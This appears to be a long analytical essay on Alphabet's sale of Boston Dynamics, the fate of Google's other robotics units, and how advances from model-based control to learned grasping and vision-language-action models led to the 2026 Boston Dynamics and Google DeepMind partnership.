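In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge is voluntary, and it leaves the company free to sell unarmed robots to an army. Boston Dynamics now has a clearer public commitment against arming robots than Google does, which in effect reverses their positions in 2013, when Google was setting limits and Boston Dynamics had Pentagon contracts.

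### Which obstacles remained in 2026

Robotics now has a clear place in Google's organization. DeepMind took in Everyday Robots, an Alphabet robotics unit, in 2023, and Intrinsic, which makes robot software, returned to Google in 2026 to work closely with DeepMind, according to techyes' *Google swallows ai robotics moonshot intrinsic*. The recent turnover has been at Boston Dynamics, where news of Playter's departure came about a month after the partnership became public. His departure matters less than Rubin's did, because a research agreement doesn't need one person to integrate nine companies.

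Boston Dynamics also has most of the independence from Google that it wanted in 2013. The old disagreement over price matters less too, because the first customers for the production Atlas are Hyundai's factories and Google no longer has to find a robot that a household can afford. But engineers in two organisations still have to share robots, data and unfinished designs. That didn't happen in 2015, even though Google owned both sides, and a contract doesn't guarantee it now.

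The image problem has, if anything, grown. Unlike the hydraulic Atlas of 2016, which could not have taken anybody's job, the production Atlas is meant for factory work. Hyundai aims to make up to 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028, according to The Robot Report. Google still let DeepMind's name appear beside Atlas at a public launch. It may find public fear of robots easier to tolerate when another company owns the robot. A simpler explanation, suggested by the dates of the 2016 emails, is that this fear never weighed very heavily in the decision to sell.

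## The view that robots could not yet learn well enough

When Boston Dynamics (2026) announced its partnership with Google DeepMind, it said it had waited until 2024 to announce plans for a commercial humanoid because only then was it clear that advances in AI had sped up the training of robots for real work. On this view, nobody could have made Atlas useful while Google owned the company, however patient the owner was.

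That statement explains a decision from 2024, seven years after Google agreed to sell. The company was also announcing a deal with an AI laboratory, which gave it a reason to present AI as what had been missing. The idea is also easier to believe now than it was in 2016. Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, have become the default for robots that handle objects, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026).

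### What Alphabet's executives said at the time

Nobody at Alphabet appears to have given this reason between 2015 and 2017, either in public or in leaked remarks. The Christian Science Monitor quotes Jonathan Rosenberg on time and money, not on what robots could learn. Astro Teller, the head of X, came a little closer when he told Replicant's staff that they would move to other work if robotics turned out not to be the practical solution to Google's problems, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up For Sale In Robotics Retreat* (2016). Doubts about learning may have prompted that warning, but the report doesn't mention any.

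Google was becoming more interested in robots that learn. Larry Page favoured end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns camera images directly into movements, but it proved unachievable at the time, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), which draws on an essay by Hans Peter Brondmo. In October 2017, four months after Alphabet announced the sale, Brondmo presented combining machine learning with robots as X's new approach in *Inside Robotics at X* (2017).

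Google may have decided that learning was the way forward and that Boston Dynamics, whose robots did not learn, had little to contribute. This explanation fits the dates better than the mistaken claim that Google gave up on robots because they could not learn, but it relies on hindsight.

The technology could still have mattered even if no one named it. Rosenberg must have had some reason to think the work would take ten years, and that reason may well have been the abilities of the robots he could see in 2015.

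### How engineers made the hydraulic Atlas walk

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from an MIT team that wrote its own software for a hydraulic Atlas. *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot*, by Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, describes a robot 188 centimetres tall that weighed 155 kilograms without its hands and had 28 powered degrees of freedom. A cable supplied electricity and cooling water and connected the robot to the computer that ran the team's software. Scott Kuindersma later led the Atlas team at Boston Dynamics.

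The software needed an estimate of the robot's position to plan its movements. Sensors measured the joints 1,000 times a second, and another sensor in the pelvis measured rotation and acceleration. The program assumed that the foot on the ground was still, calculated the pelvis's position from the leg's joint angles, and combined the result with the pelvis sensor's readings 333 times a second. The estimate typically drifted by 1.2 to 1.5 centimetres with each step, so after ten steps it could be off by more than the width of a hand. Laser scans of the surroundings kept the error within 2 centimetres, but the team usually did not use them because it could not test them among the moving crowds it expected at a competition.

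To plan a walk, a human pilot marked places where the ground looked safe. The program expanded each mark into a large patch free of obstacles and then chose the footsteps. A variable Y(i, j) equals 1 if step j lands on patch i and 0 otherwise. For every step, the sum of Y(i, j) over all the patches must equal 1, so each step lands on exactly one patch. Other constraints keep each step within reach of the one before. With five patches and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to assign steps to patches. The team chose an objective function whose shape usually lets the solver discard most of them without checking each one.

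The robot then had to stay balanced while it took those steps. The important quantity is the centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the ground's upward push effectively acts. If the centre of mass stays at a constant height h, its horizontal acceleration is

a = (g ÷ h) × (r − c),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and c is the centre of pressure. Suppose h is 1 metre and the centre of mass is 5 centimetres ahead of the centre of pressure. The robot then accelerates forward at about 0.5 metres per second squared. To slow down, it has to press on the ground at a point ahead of its centre of mass, and that point cannot lie beyond its toes. A controller that reacts too late runs out of foot, so it has to plan ahead.

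About 800 times a second, the program calculated the joint accelerations and ground forces that would follow the plan as closely as possible without violating the laws of motion, making a foot slip or exceeding a joint's limits. When the robot stood on both feet, the program had to solve for 90 unknowns subject to 30 equations and 112 inequalities. Each solution took about a fifth of a millisecond during ordinary walking. Another loop then adjusted the hydraulic valves 1,000 times a second.

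This worked well. The hydraulic Atlas walked at 0.4 metres per second, about 13 times as fast as with the cautious controller it came with. It climbed narrow stairs, crossed tilted cinder blocks and carried an 8.5-kilogram aluminium truss that was missing from the software's model. The robot did not have to learn any of this from experience, but it did need a person to interpret the scene. In a talk published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a member of the team describes leaving the "really, really hard problems", such as recognising objects, to a human who could solve them with a few clicks.

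Boston Dynamics' engineers were still using model-based control years after Google sold the company. For the 2021 parkour videos, they designed each jump and vault in advance and stored it in a library, as Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains. The controller adjusted the timing, posture and forces of these templates as the hydraulic Atlas ran. If somebody moved a box half a metre to the side, the robot could still find it and jump on it, but it stopped if they moved the box too far.

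Handling objects required even more modelling. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes how the hydraulic Atlas carried a plank and threw a 7.8-kilogram tool bag onto a platform. The engineers gave the controller an explicit model of the object so that it could predict how the extra weight would affect the robot. A wrong prediction usually made the robot fall over. Kuindersma admits in Boston Dynamics' *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* that parkour "doesn't force you to address" many important problems, and picking an unfamiliar part out of a heap is surely one of them.

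### Eight tasks in an hour

The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested such robots outside their laboratories. At the finals in June 2015, five months before Rosenberg's meeting, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power supplies, and the organisers degraded the radio link to the operators, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

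According to The Robot Report, three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes with a robot that had both legs and wheels. The best hydraulic Atlas, run by the Florida research institute IHMC, came second in just over 50 minutes. It averaged more than six minutes a task, including the time spent moving between tasks, while a worker on a car assembly line often has about a minute for each car.

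The robots also fell often. IHMC's Atlas fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a software bug that extensive testing had missed. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* recounts that it fell again after its second run, when its operators had it walk in a circle to celebrate, on a damaged hip. MIT's Atlas damaged its right arm in a fall, but its operators switched to the left arm and it went on to climb the stairs, according to Engadget (2015). The joint Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon team had the most dependable Atlas. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that it completed seven tasks on each day without a fall or any physical help. But it worked slowly, finishing its first run with about 30 seconds left.

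Accounts differ on how much the robots did for themselves. IHMC's researchers describe their 2015 performance as "scrupulous direct teleoperation" in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected reports from the teams and concluded that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically, an operator pointed out the valve or door handle, and the robot kept its balance and planned its steps, which the operator could correct. No robot could have followed a plain instruction to find valve 204 and turn it once.

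Atkeson and colleagues wrote that the robots' "behaviors were fragile." Most teams had only one plan for each task, written for objects they already knew. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot fell after a 4-centimetre error in its software's estimate of the ground height.

Atkeson and colleagues concluded from these failures that better ways for people to control robots would be the most cost-effective improvement, because the top six teams had all suffered from serious operator errors. They also wanted more sensors and sturdier machines. Their Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, before something broke. They did complain of weak perception and autonomy, and noted that self-driving car companies were hiring the students who could have helped. But these engineers had just spent months programming an Atlas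 and did not single out a lack of machine learning, so it is unlikely that Rosenberg was privately blaming it.

### Google's robot arms learn to grasp

Meanwhile, researchers at Google were training robot arms to pick things up. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues) appeared in March 2016, the month Bloomberg revealed the planned sale of Boston Dynamics. Over two months, between 6 and 14 arms made more than 800,000 attempts to lift household and office objects out of bins. People only had to change the objects and switch the system on. Each robot checked its own success by measuring whether its fingers had closed completely and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after it dropped whatever it was holding.

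The team used these attempts to train a neural network to estimate, from a camera image and a possible gripper movement, the probability that the movement would lead to a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the program scored 64 candidates, kept the best six, and generated 64 more that resembled them, continuing for three rounds. It repeated this process two to five times a second, so the arm could correct its aim if an object moved.

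The arm grasped more reliably as it trained on more data. When emptying a bin, it failed on 37% of its first 30 grasps after training on roughly the first quarter of the data, 25% after half and 17.5% after all of it. A hand-designed system failed on 51%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hand-designed system depended on a depth camera about a metre from the table, which could not make out small, flat objects. Many practical systems avoid this problem by mounting the camera on the robot's wrist.

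Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to make the arms plan further ahead. A robot earned 1 point if it was holding an object above a set height at the end of an attempt, and lost 0.05 points for each step it took before then. The value of an action was its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it led to. With a discount of 0.9, pushing two blocks apart before a grasp that is sure to succeed is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.85. Grabbing at once with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5, so the robot should push first. The trained arms did separate blocks before grasping them, and one knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

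Seven arms made 580,000 attempts for this experiment in about 800 robot-hours over four months. Another 28,000 attempts with the latest version of the controller raised the success rate on unfamiliar objects from 87% to 96%. In the table, success means lifting an object.

| Test and system | Training attempts | Success when objects went back in the bin | Success over 30 grasps while emptying a bin |
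|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, designed by hand | None | 65% | 49% |
| 2016, Levine and colleagues | Over 800,000 | 80% | 83% |
| 2018, same method as Levine and colleagues | 900,000 | 78% | 72% |
| 2018, Kalashnikov and colleagues | 608,000 | 96% | 76% |

The 2016 and 2018 tests used different objects, so the newer system's 76% in 2018 does not mean it was worse than the system that scored 83% in 2016. On the 2018 test, it beat the older method by four percentage points when emptying a bin and by 18 points when objects were put back. The last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner, and the newer system emptied the bin in only two of its five trials.

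The robot's misses were concentrated on awkward objects, which matters more to a factory than the 96% success rate. A robot that tries to lift 1,000 parts a day and misses 4% of them has to retry 40. If those misses were random, a second attempt would leave only one or two parts behind, but this robot would probably miss the awkward ones again.

Brondmo was unimpressed by how slowly the robots learned. In the 2024 essay, quoted in Slashdot's *What a Google Exec Learned After 7 Years*, he wrote that seven robots practising for months to pick up a toy was not going to be enough. After X's robots had learned to sort office waste, he told The Robot Report that applying what they had learned to a different task "could prove to be impossible".

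### A new part arrives at the factory

Suppose a car factory wants a robot to move a new bracket, longer and heavier than the old one, from a bin to a rack. With model-based control, an engineer can easily adjust the robot's balance by entering the new bracket's size and weight, and the same equations give how far the robot must lean. It takes longer to give the vision software a description of the new shape, choose where the fingers should grip it, design a path out of the bin that doesn't hit the sides, and work out how to turn the bracket into its slot. Engineers then have to test all of this with the bracket lying at awkward angles. If each new part took one engineer two weeks, 50 parts would take that engineer about two years.

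Google's 2016 system could probably have lifted the new bracket without reprogramming, as long as the bracket was no bigger than the objects used in training, which were 4 to 20 centimetres long. The system would also have needed a bracket that its arm could pinch from above and a bin with a flat bottom. Levine and colleagues did not expect it to work well on shelves, in narrow spaces or on a very different robot. The system was built to lift any object it could, so it could not be told to take the bracket and leave the bolts. It also did not plan how to put a part into a rack.

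Teaching an arm to fill the rack would have required a new score and many new attempts. In the 2018 result, just learning to lift things took 800 robot-hours, equal to seven arms working day and night for almost five days. Those arms also began with a simple program that already succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. Such a clumsy program would hardly ever have got a bracket into a tight slot, so the robot would rarely have scored.

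Practising on a hydraulic Atlas would have been even harder than practising on arms bolted in place, which don't fall over and can work unattended at night. If an Atlas broke down once every 24 working hours, 800 hours of practice would have meant about 33 repairs.

Perhaps, therefore, a combined team from Google and Boston Dynamics could have built a humanoid in 2016 that walked to a bin and lifted something out. It would still have needed a person, or a new program for each part, to do the rest of the job. Better management might have brought the two groups together sooner, but it would not have given them the method they both lacked. Ten years was a reasonable guess for a general-purpose humanoid, whether or not Rosenberg knew the technical reasons.

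### The products that needed little learning

One objection to this view is that Boston Dynamics launched commercial robots without waiting for the AI of the 2020s. The survey *Optimization-Based Control* credits methods like those used on the hydraulic Atlas with a central role in the progress that led to the first practical legged robots, and gives Spot as its example. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that Spot robots had walked more than 250,000 kilometres, inspecting factories and helping to dismantle nuclear plants.

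These robots do narrow work, however. On an inspection, Spot carries sensors and touches its surroundings mostly with its feet, a kind of contact Boston Dynamics already knew how to model. Stretch handles boxes, which have much simpler shapes than a heap of brackets. Atlas, by contrast, was supposed to do almost any physical job a person could.

This answers the objection for Atlas but not for the whole company. Google also sold Spot, a four-legged robot that needed much less from machine learning. If executives had thought only the humanoid Atlas was premature, they could have paused it and kept Spot.

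They had less reason to do so if they wanted only a general-purpose robot. Page had asked for a home robot. A Spot could have walked through a living room in 2017, but it could not have tidied it, because almost every object in a home is unfamiliar and people constantly move things around.

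## What Google's other robot groups show about the reasons

Alphabet had several other robot groups, and what happened to them provides a rough test of the possible reasons it sold Boston Dynamics. If the problem was specific to Boston Dynamics, the other groups should have done well. If Alphabet was unwilling to wait for revenue, it should have dropped them too. If it preferred robots that learn to robots whose movements engineers design, it should have kept the groups that worked on learning.

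### Schaft and the smaller purchases of 2013

Schaft, the Japanese humanoid maker, is the closest match to Boston Dynamics. Yuto Nakanishi and other University of Tokyo researchers founded it in 2012. They could not find investors in Japan and asked Google for help. Schaft's robot won the first contest of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2013, just after Google bought the company, but did not compete in the 2015 finals.

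In June 2017 Alphabet agreed to sell Boston Dynamics and Schaft to SoftBank, but only the Boston Dynamics sale went through. Tobe (2017), in *Google robotics*, lists Schaft as sold because he wrote before the deal's collapse became public. According to a Nikkei report reproduced by S&T Office Tokyo as *Google parent to pull plug on bipedal robot development*, one or more Schaft employees refused to join SoftBank. Alphabet's spokesperson blamed "Softbank's decision not to move forward" and said Alphabet had explored many options before deciding to close Schaft. Both accounts may be true, since a buyer of a small research company is mostly paying for its people.

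Alphabet confirmed in November 2018 that it was closing Schaft. It was helping the staff find new jobs, mostly outside Alphabet, according to Engadget's *Google is shutting down its SCHAFT robotics unit* (2018). Alphabet could have kept employing these engineers, and its decision not to is hard to explain if it objected only to Boston Dynamics. Schaft was also secretive and much less famous, so public alarm about its robots can hardly have been the reason.

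Alphabet never said why it wanted to sell Schaft. VentureBeat ruled out technical failure and suspected an unclear path to market. MIT Technology Review thought the closure might signal a turn towards more practical work with ordinary robot arms, and noted that two-legged robots were far from commercially viable. These are journalists' inferences, but they are consistent with what Jonathan Rosenberg had said about Replicant as a whole.

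The smaller companies had more obvious customers. Redwood Robotics was developing arms for small and medium-sized factories, and Industrial Perception made a vision system for loading and unloading trucks. Meka built robots for university laboratories, and Holomni made powered wheels that let a vehicle move in any direction. Bot & Dolly supplied robotic cameras to film-makers, with help from Autofuss, a design and marketing firm. Rubin had said Google would start with manufacturing, such as electronics assembly, which people mostly did by hand.

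None of the companies Google had acquired had robots in use outside Alphabet's offices, according to an October 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek article that Tobe quotes. At least three senior roboticists had left within a few months. More were likely to follow, because Google stock options typically took four years to vest and the fourth anniversary of the purchases was close. Aaron Edsinger, who co-founded Meka and later proposed the low-cost four-legged robot, had already gone.

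The smaller companies are better evidence for the leadership explanation than Boston Dynamics is. A truck-unloading system like Industrial Perception's doesn't need to walk and isn't frightening. Boston Dynamics now sells a robot for that job, Stretch, so there was a market. If Google couldn't turn Industrial Perception's work into a product in nearly four years, the difficulty of building humanoids was not its only problem.

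By Tobe's account, Boston Dynamics and Schaft both operated separately from Google's other robotics acquisitions. This separation may have affected how Alphabet got rid of the two companies more than whether it wanted to, because there isn't much left to sell once a company's engineers have scattered across a larger organisation.

### Teller's condition

X took over the rest of Replicant in December 2015. Around that time, Astro Teller warned that Replicant's staff would have to work on other things if robots were not the practical answer to Google's problems. Bloomberg's account of the warning, reproduced by Slashdot, relies on one person who was at the meeting, and 9to5Google only repeats that account.

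Teller's condition was about what the robots were for, while Rosenberg's was about when they would pay for themselves. Hans Peter Brondmo made the same point as Teller in a 2017 post about X. He wrote that a delivery drone is a robot, but people think of it in terms of the problem it solves, and that "building cool robot technology" was not an end in itself. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, had spent two decades building the best legged machine it could and leaving the search for uses until later.

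In the same post, however, Brondmo wrote that the "final" answer for many uses of robots could be decades away. Alphabet had just sold Boston Dynamics, but it would apparently tolerate a long wait from a group, like X's, that it thought was cheaper or more useful to the rest of the company.

### Everyday Robots

Brondmo's group at X became Everyday Robots, and its method was the opposite of Boston Dynamics' at the time. X's *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project* concluded that "you have to teach machines" to do helpful tasks in changeable places because you cannot program them to. The group's robot had one arm on a wheeled base, so it didn't have to balance on legs.

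By November 2021, more than 100 prototypes were working in Google's offices, according to *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* (Brondmo, 2021). They sorted waste, wiped café tables with a squeegee and opened meeting-room doors to see whether chairs were missing. The team also used what the robots had learned from opening doors to teach them to push in chairs. Brondmo took this as an early sign that a general-purpose learning robot was possible.

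The robots had become much quicker to train. In 2016, one robot would have needed four months to learn a simple grasp that worked 75% of the time. In 2021, a robot learned to open doors with a 90% success rate after less than a day of real-world practice. That is roughly a hundredth of the time, but the tasks differ and the later figure leaves out the practice in simulation. A 90% success rate is also still too low for a product, because a robot that tries 50 doors a day would need someone's help with five of them.

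Everyday Robots left X that month to become a separate Alphabet company. Alphabet closed it about fifteen months later, in February 2023, during a round of cuts that removed about 12,000 jobs. Everyday Robots employed more than 200 people, according to *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023). A former employee told Wired that the team could never decide whether it was doing advanced research or building a product. The cuts also left more than 100 robots switched off, according to *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023).

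Some of them were switched back on. X's *Everyday Robots* says that the hardware still supports research at Google DeepMind and that the company "graduated to Google" in 2023. Wessling's article from the time reported that part of the team and some of the technology were going to Google Research. The two accounts are consistent because Google merged Google Brain, the part of Google Research that had worked with Everyday Robots, into DeepMind in April 2023. Everyday Robots therefore closed as a business, but its research continued under another name. Alphabet has not said how many of the 200 people kept their jobs.

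Brondmo has since argued that Silicon Valley lacks the patience for this work. He led the project, so he would think it deserved more time, but his estimate of what it needed shows why a finance department might have objected. He now believes that training a robot end to end, for anything beyond narrow tasks, will take data from "many, many thousands, maybe even millions" of robots, as Axios quotes him. Even 5,000 robots would have been about fifty times the fleet he had, and Alphabet would have had to build and maintain them before it had a customer.

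### Intrinsic and the researchers at Google DeepMind

Intrinsic left X in July 2021 to become an Alphabet company for industrial robotics (Fortune, 2021). It makes software for robots that other companies build. A developer builds a task from ready-made "skills", such as finding a part or inserting it by feel, tests the sequence in simulation and then runs it on a real robot. Some skills use AI and engineers write others by hand, so Intrinsic never committed to machine learning as Everyday Robots did.

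The cost-cutting of early 2023 also affected Intrinsic, which laid off 40 people in January, nearly 20% of its staff, according to The Information. It must have had a little over 200 employees before the cuts, about as many as Everyday Robots. The two units are unusually comparable because both came out of X in 2021 and faced the same cuts within weeks of each other. Alphabet closed Everyday Robots, which had relied entirely on learning, and trimmed Intrinsic, which sold software to factories. A preference for learning would be expected to produce the opposite result.

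Intrinsic moved into Google in February 2026, a month after Google DeepMind announced its partnership with Boston Dynamics. It remains a distinct group but uses Gemini models and Google's cloud service, and works closely with Google DeepMind. Intrinsic said it moved because AI for robotics had grown rapidly over the previous two years and because it saw a chance to get research into factories faster. It named Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, among the companies building with its software. But it published no revenue figures, and a unit struggling to cover its costs could have given similar reasons.

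In September 2026 Intrinsic released its core infrastructure as open-source software (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*). This suggests that Google is in no rush to earn money directly from the software. A month later, in *Intrinsic CEO Wendy Tan White on ‘Democratizing’ Robotics* (Javed, 2026), Tan White discussed how robots could help small manufacturers. Redwood Robotics was aiming at much the same customers when Google bought it thirteen years earlier.

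Of Google's robot groups, its robotics researchers faced the least disruption. Vincent Vanhoucke founded their team, now part of Google DeepMind, after working on speech and image recognition at Google Brain, according to Google Research's *Vincent Vanhoucke*. In 2019 Google presented the group to the press as a fresh start in robotics, emphasising simpler machines with better software over humanoids, Futurism reported. The team later used Everyday Robots' machines to train RT-1, an early model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Vanhoucke has since moved to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, but the work continues. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released new Gemini Robotics models, including one that can adapt to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data.

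### Comparing the explanations

| Unit | Approach | Outcome | Reason given by Alphabet or the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaft | Two-legged robots | Sale to SoftBank failed; closed after November 2018 announcement | SoftBank withdrew; other options did not work out |
| Six smaller 2013 purchases | Arms, vision, wheels, film equipment | No robots in use outside Alphabet by October 2017 | None found |
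| Everyday Robots | Learning, on its own wheeled robots | Business closed 2023; some staff and technology went to Google's researchers | Budget cuts |
| Intrinsic | Software for other companies' robots, partly learned | Cut by a fifth in 2023; joined Google 2026 | Closer work with Gemini, Cloud and Google DeepMind |
| Google's robotics researchers | Learning | Now part of Google DeepMind | None needed |

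Of the possible explanations, the idea that Boston Dynamics was a special case fits this evidence worst. Schaft was less famous but ended similarly, and the smaller companies produced nothing to sell, although several of them had easier problems. Boston Dynamics' engineers may have been difficult colleagues, but Google was also failing to manage its other robotics groups well.

The wait for revenue explains more of Alphabet's decisions. It closed Schaft and Everyday Robots, which had no product, and kept Intrinsic, which had industrial users. But Alphabet can't have been applying Rosenberg's rule that revenue should cover costs. In the third quarter of 2018, just before it closed Schaft, its "Other Bets" (the businesses outside Google) had revenue of $146 million and an operating loss of $727 million, according to the Nikkei report. Revenue covered about 17% of their costs, a slightly smaller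 share than at Boston Dynamics in 2022 or 2025, yet Alphabet kept some of these businesses, including Waymo and the drone company Wing.

A preference for learning explains why the researchers succeeded and what Google kept from Everyday Robots, but not why Everyday Robots closed as a business or why Intrinsic survived.

Every row of the table fits the same pattern, in which Alphabet kept paying for robot research and software but stopped paying to develop its own robots when they had no clear customer. Boston Dynamics was in the second group in 2016. However, this pattern comes from looking at the outcomes first, and it is easy to find some pattern that fits five rows. The cases also aren't independent. The same executives made many of the decisions, the first two rows share Rubin's departure, and the same wave of cuts hit Everyday Robots and Intrinsic. The official reasons don't settle much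 either, because "budget cuts" explains why Alphabet wanted to save money but not why it chose these groups to cut.

The rule at least fits what Google has done since. Intrinsic calls its platform "the Android of robotics", meaning software that works across many makers' machines, and The Information's *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla's Apple* applies the same comparison to Google DeepMind. Android succeeded on phones that other companies built, but Rubin, who created it, later bought robot makers. In the 2026 partnership, Google DeepMind instead supplies the models, and Boston Dynamics builds Atlas at its owners' expense.

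## The case that new AI models made the partnership possible

Google DeepMind's contribution to the 2026 partnership is a kind of model that did not exist when Google owned Boston Dynamics. In 2017, Google had robot arms that could lift objects out of a bin, and Boston Dynamics had robots that could keep their balance. By September 2025, Google DeepMind had one model that could follow written instructions on three different robots, including a humanoid. Boston Dynamics, meanwhile, could teach Atlas a new whole-body movement in about a day. People who think the partnership needed these AI models can point out that each company now had roughly what the other lacked.

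### Teaching Atlas to move in simulation

Engineers designed the hydraulic Atlas's jumps and vaults one at a time. Boston Dynamics can now train such movements by reinforcement learning. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026) describes a method that the company developed with the RAI Institute, a robotics research laboratory, and tested on an electric Atlas about 1.8 metres tall, presumably the prototype. The researchers start with a recording of a person walking, crawling or turning a cartwheel, and fit it to the robot's limbs. A simulated Atlas then tries to copy the recording, and its score rises as the match improves. Fifty times a second, the controller takes in the next pose from the recording, the readings from the robot's sensors and its own last output, then calculates small corrections to the recorded joint angles.

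The training software cuts long recordings into short pieces and practises most on the pieces where the simulated robot fails. For the most violent movements, a simulated force holds the robot up at first and fades as the robot improves. Random pushes and changes in friction and weight make the controller less sensitive to errors in the simulation. Training one skill takes about ten hours on a single graphics processor, and the controller then works on the real robot without further practice. A phone video can replace the studio recording, so the team could film a movement and have a robot perform it the same day.

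Learning made little difference to ordinary walking. In a simulated comparison with Boston Dynamics' own model-based controller, joint angles differed from the recording by about 3 degrees on average with either method, and the model-based controller was slightly more accurate. The learned controller was better at jogging. The model-based controller failed completely at three of the six movements, including rolling on all fours. It isn't built to use knees, forearms or the torso, and unlike the learned controller, it needs engineers to specify in advance when each hand or foot will touch the ground.

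For a factory, the main gains are in how quickly engineers can add a new movement and in movements where the robot leans or kneels on something. The work also has large gaps. On real robots, Sleiman and colleagues used a separate controller for each skill, assumed flat, non-slippery ground, and used no cameras. A smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, climbed onto a 75-centimetre box without seeing it. It succeeded whenever it started within 10 centimetres and about 17 degrees of the expected position, but it could fail outside that range.

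Boston Dynamics did this work without Google DeepMind's models, so it did not need the partnership for learned movement. It still needed a way for Atlas to see the box, understand what somebody wanted done with it and choose a movement.

### How a picture and a sentence become a movement

Google DeepMind's answer is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one from a vision-language model, which has already learned from an enormous number of web pages and images how to answer questions about pictures. A vision-language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Google's researchers found that it could produce movements the same way if they wrote each movement as a row of numbers and treated the numbers as words.

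In an example from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a robot "I'm hungry". The model first writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, and then the action "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number controls whether the robot stops. The next three move its hand along three axes, the following three rotate the hand, and the last sets the gripper.

Each of the last seven numbers is a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose the hand can shift up to 10 centimetres in either direction. Neighbouring values are then about 0.8 millimetres apart, and the middle of the scale means no movement. The 128 leaves the hand almost where it was along the first axis, while the 124 and the 136 shift it by about 3 and 7 millimetres along the other two. The robot makes this movement and takes another picture, which the model uses to produce the next row of numbers. This lets the robot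 correct its aim as it goes.

RT-2 was slow. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was far too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre. It produced one to three actions a second, so an arm that needed 30 small movements to reach a can would have taken at least ten seconds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) describes a faster design with two parts. In one of the company's tests, a two-armed robot is told to put the top-left bunch of green grapes into the right-hand compartment of a grey box. The robot sends the instruction and its camera images of the table to a data centre, where the larger part of the model, called the backbone, processes them. The backbone is a compressed version of Google DeepMind's embodied reasoning model (ER), a vision-language model with extra training in locating objects, judging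 space and planning. It has to distinguish these grapes from any others and identify the correct compartment.

The backbone responds in under 160 milliseconds. The decoder, a smaller part on the robot's own computer, turns the response into a short sequence of arm movements called an action chunk. Getting from the picture to the finished chunk takes about 250 milliseconds. The robot then carries out the chunk at 50 movements a second, and the cycle repeats with new pictures. If the grapes roll away, the next pictures show where they went and the next chunk moves the hand there.

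The chunks make the motion smooth. At 50 movements a second, the arm makes 12.5 movements during a delay of 250 milliseconds. Each chunk must therefore contain at least 13 movements, or the arm would run out and pause while it waited for the next chunk.

A robot that reacts to pictures a quarter of a second old can pick up grapes, but it could not keep a humanoid upright. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor, at rest, and 5 centimetres ahead of the centre of pressure under its feet. If nothing corrects this, the same balance equation that MIT's team used for the hydraulic Atlas gives the gap after *t* seconds as

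5 × cosh(3.13*t*) centimetres.

The horizontal gap between the centre of mass and the centre of pressure is 6.6 centimetres after one 250-millisecond cycle and 12.5 centimetres after two. If the centre of pressure is in the middle of a 25-centimetre foot, the centre of mass is above the toe after two cycles. This is why the controller on the hydraulic Atlas recalculated its forces about 800 times a second.

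A VLA of this type therefore needs a fast controller underneath it. *Gemini Robotics* also notes that, for safety, older control methods must still handle stability, collisions and contact forces, depending on the robot and its surroundings. The natural division of work is for Google DeepMind's model to determine where the hands go and for Boston Dynamics' controller to keep the robot balanced as they move. Neither company would have to give up what it does best. Having to do so was one source of friction when Google owned both.

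### What web pages added to robot data

RT-2's predecessor, *RT-1*, learned almost entirely from robot demonstrations. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) had people demonstrate tasks on 13 of Everyday Robots' one-armed machines in mock office kitchens. In 17 months they collected about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions, such as moving a can next to a bag of crisps. They then trained a model with only 35 million parameters, small enough to output three actions a second. The model compressed each of the last six camera images to eight tokens, so it had only 48 tokens to process before each movement.

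RT-1 succeeded at 97% of more than 200 instructions from its training data and 76% of 21 new ones. The new instructions were fairly close to the old ones, since they recombined verbs and objects from the training data. RT-1 succeeded at 83% of tasks when the researchers added distracting objects, but only 59% when they changed the background, for example by moving to another kitchen or covering the counter with a patterned cloth. A controller this sensitive to its background would have trouble in a factory whose lighting changes during the day.

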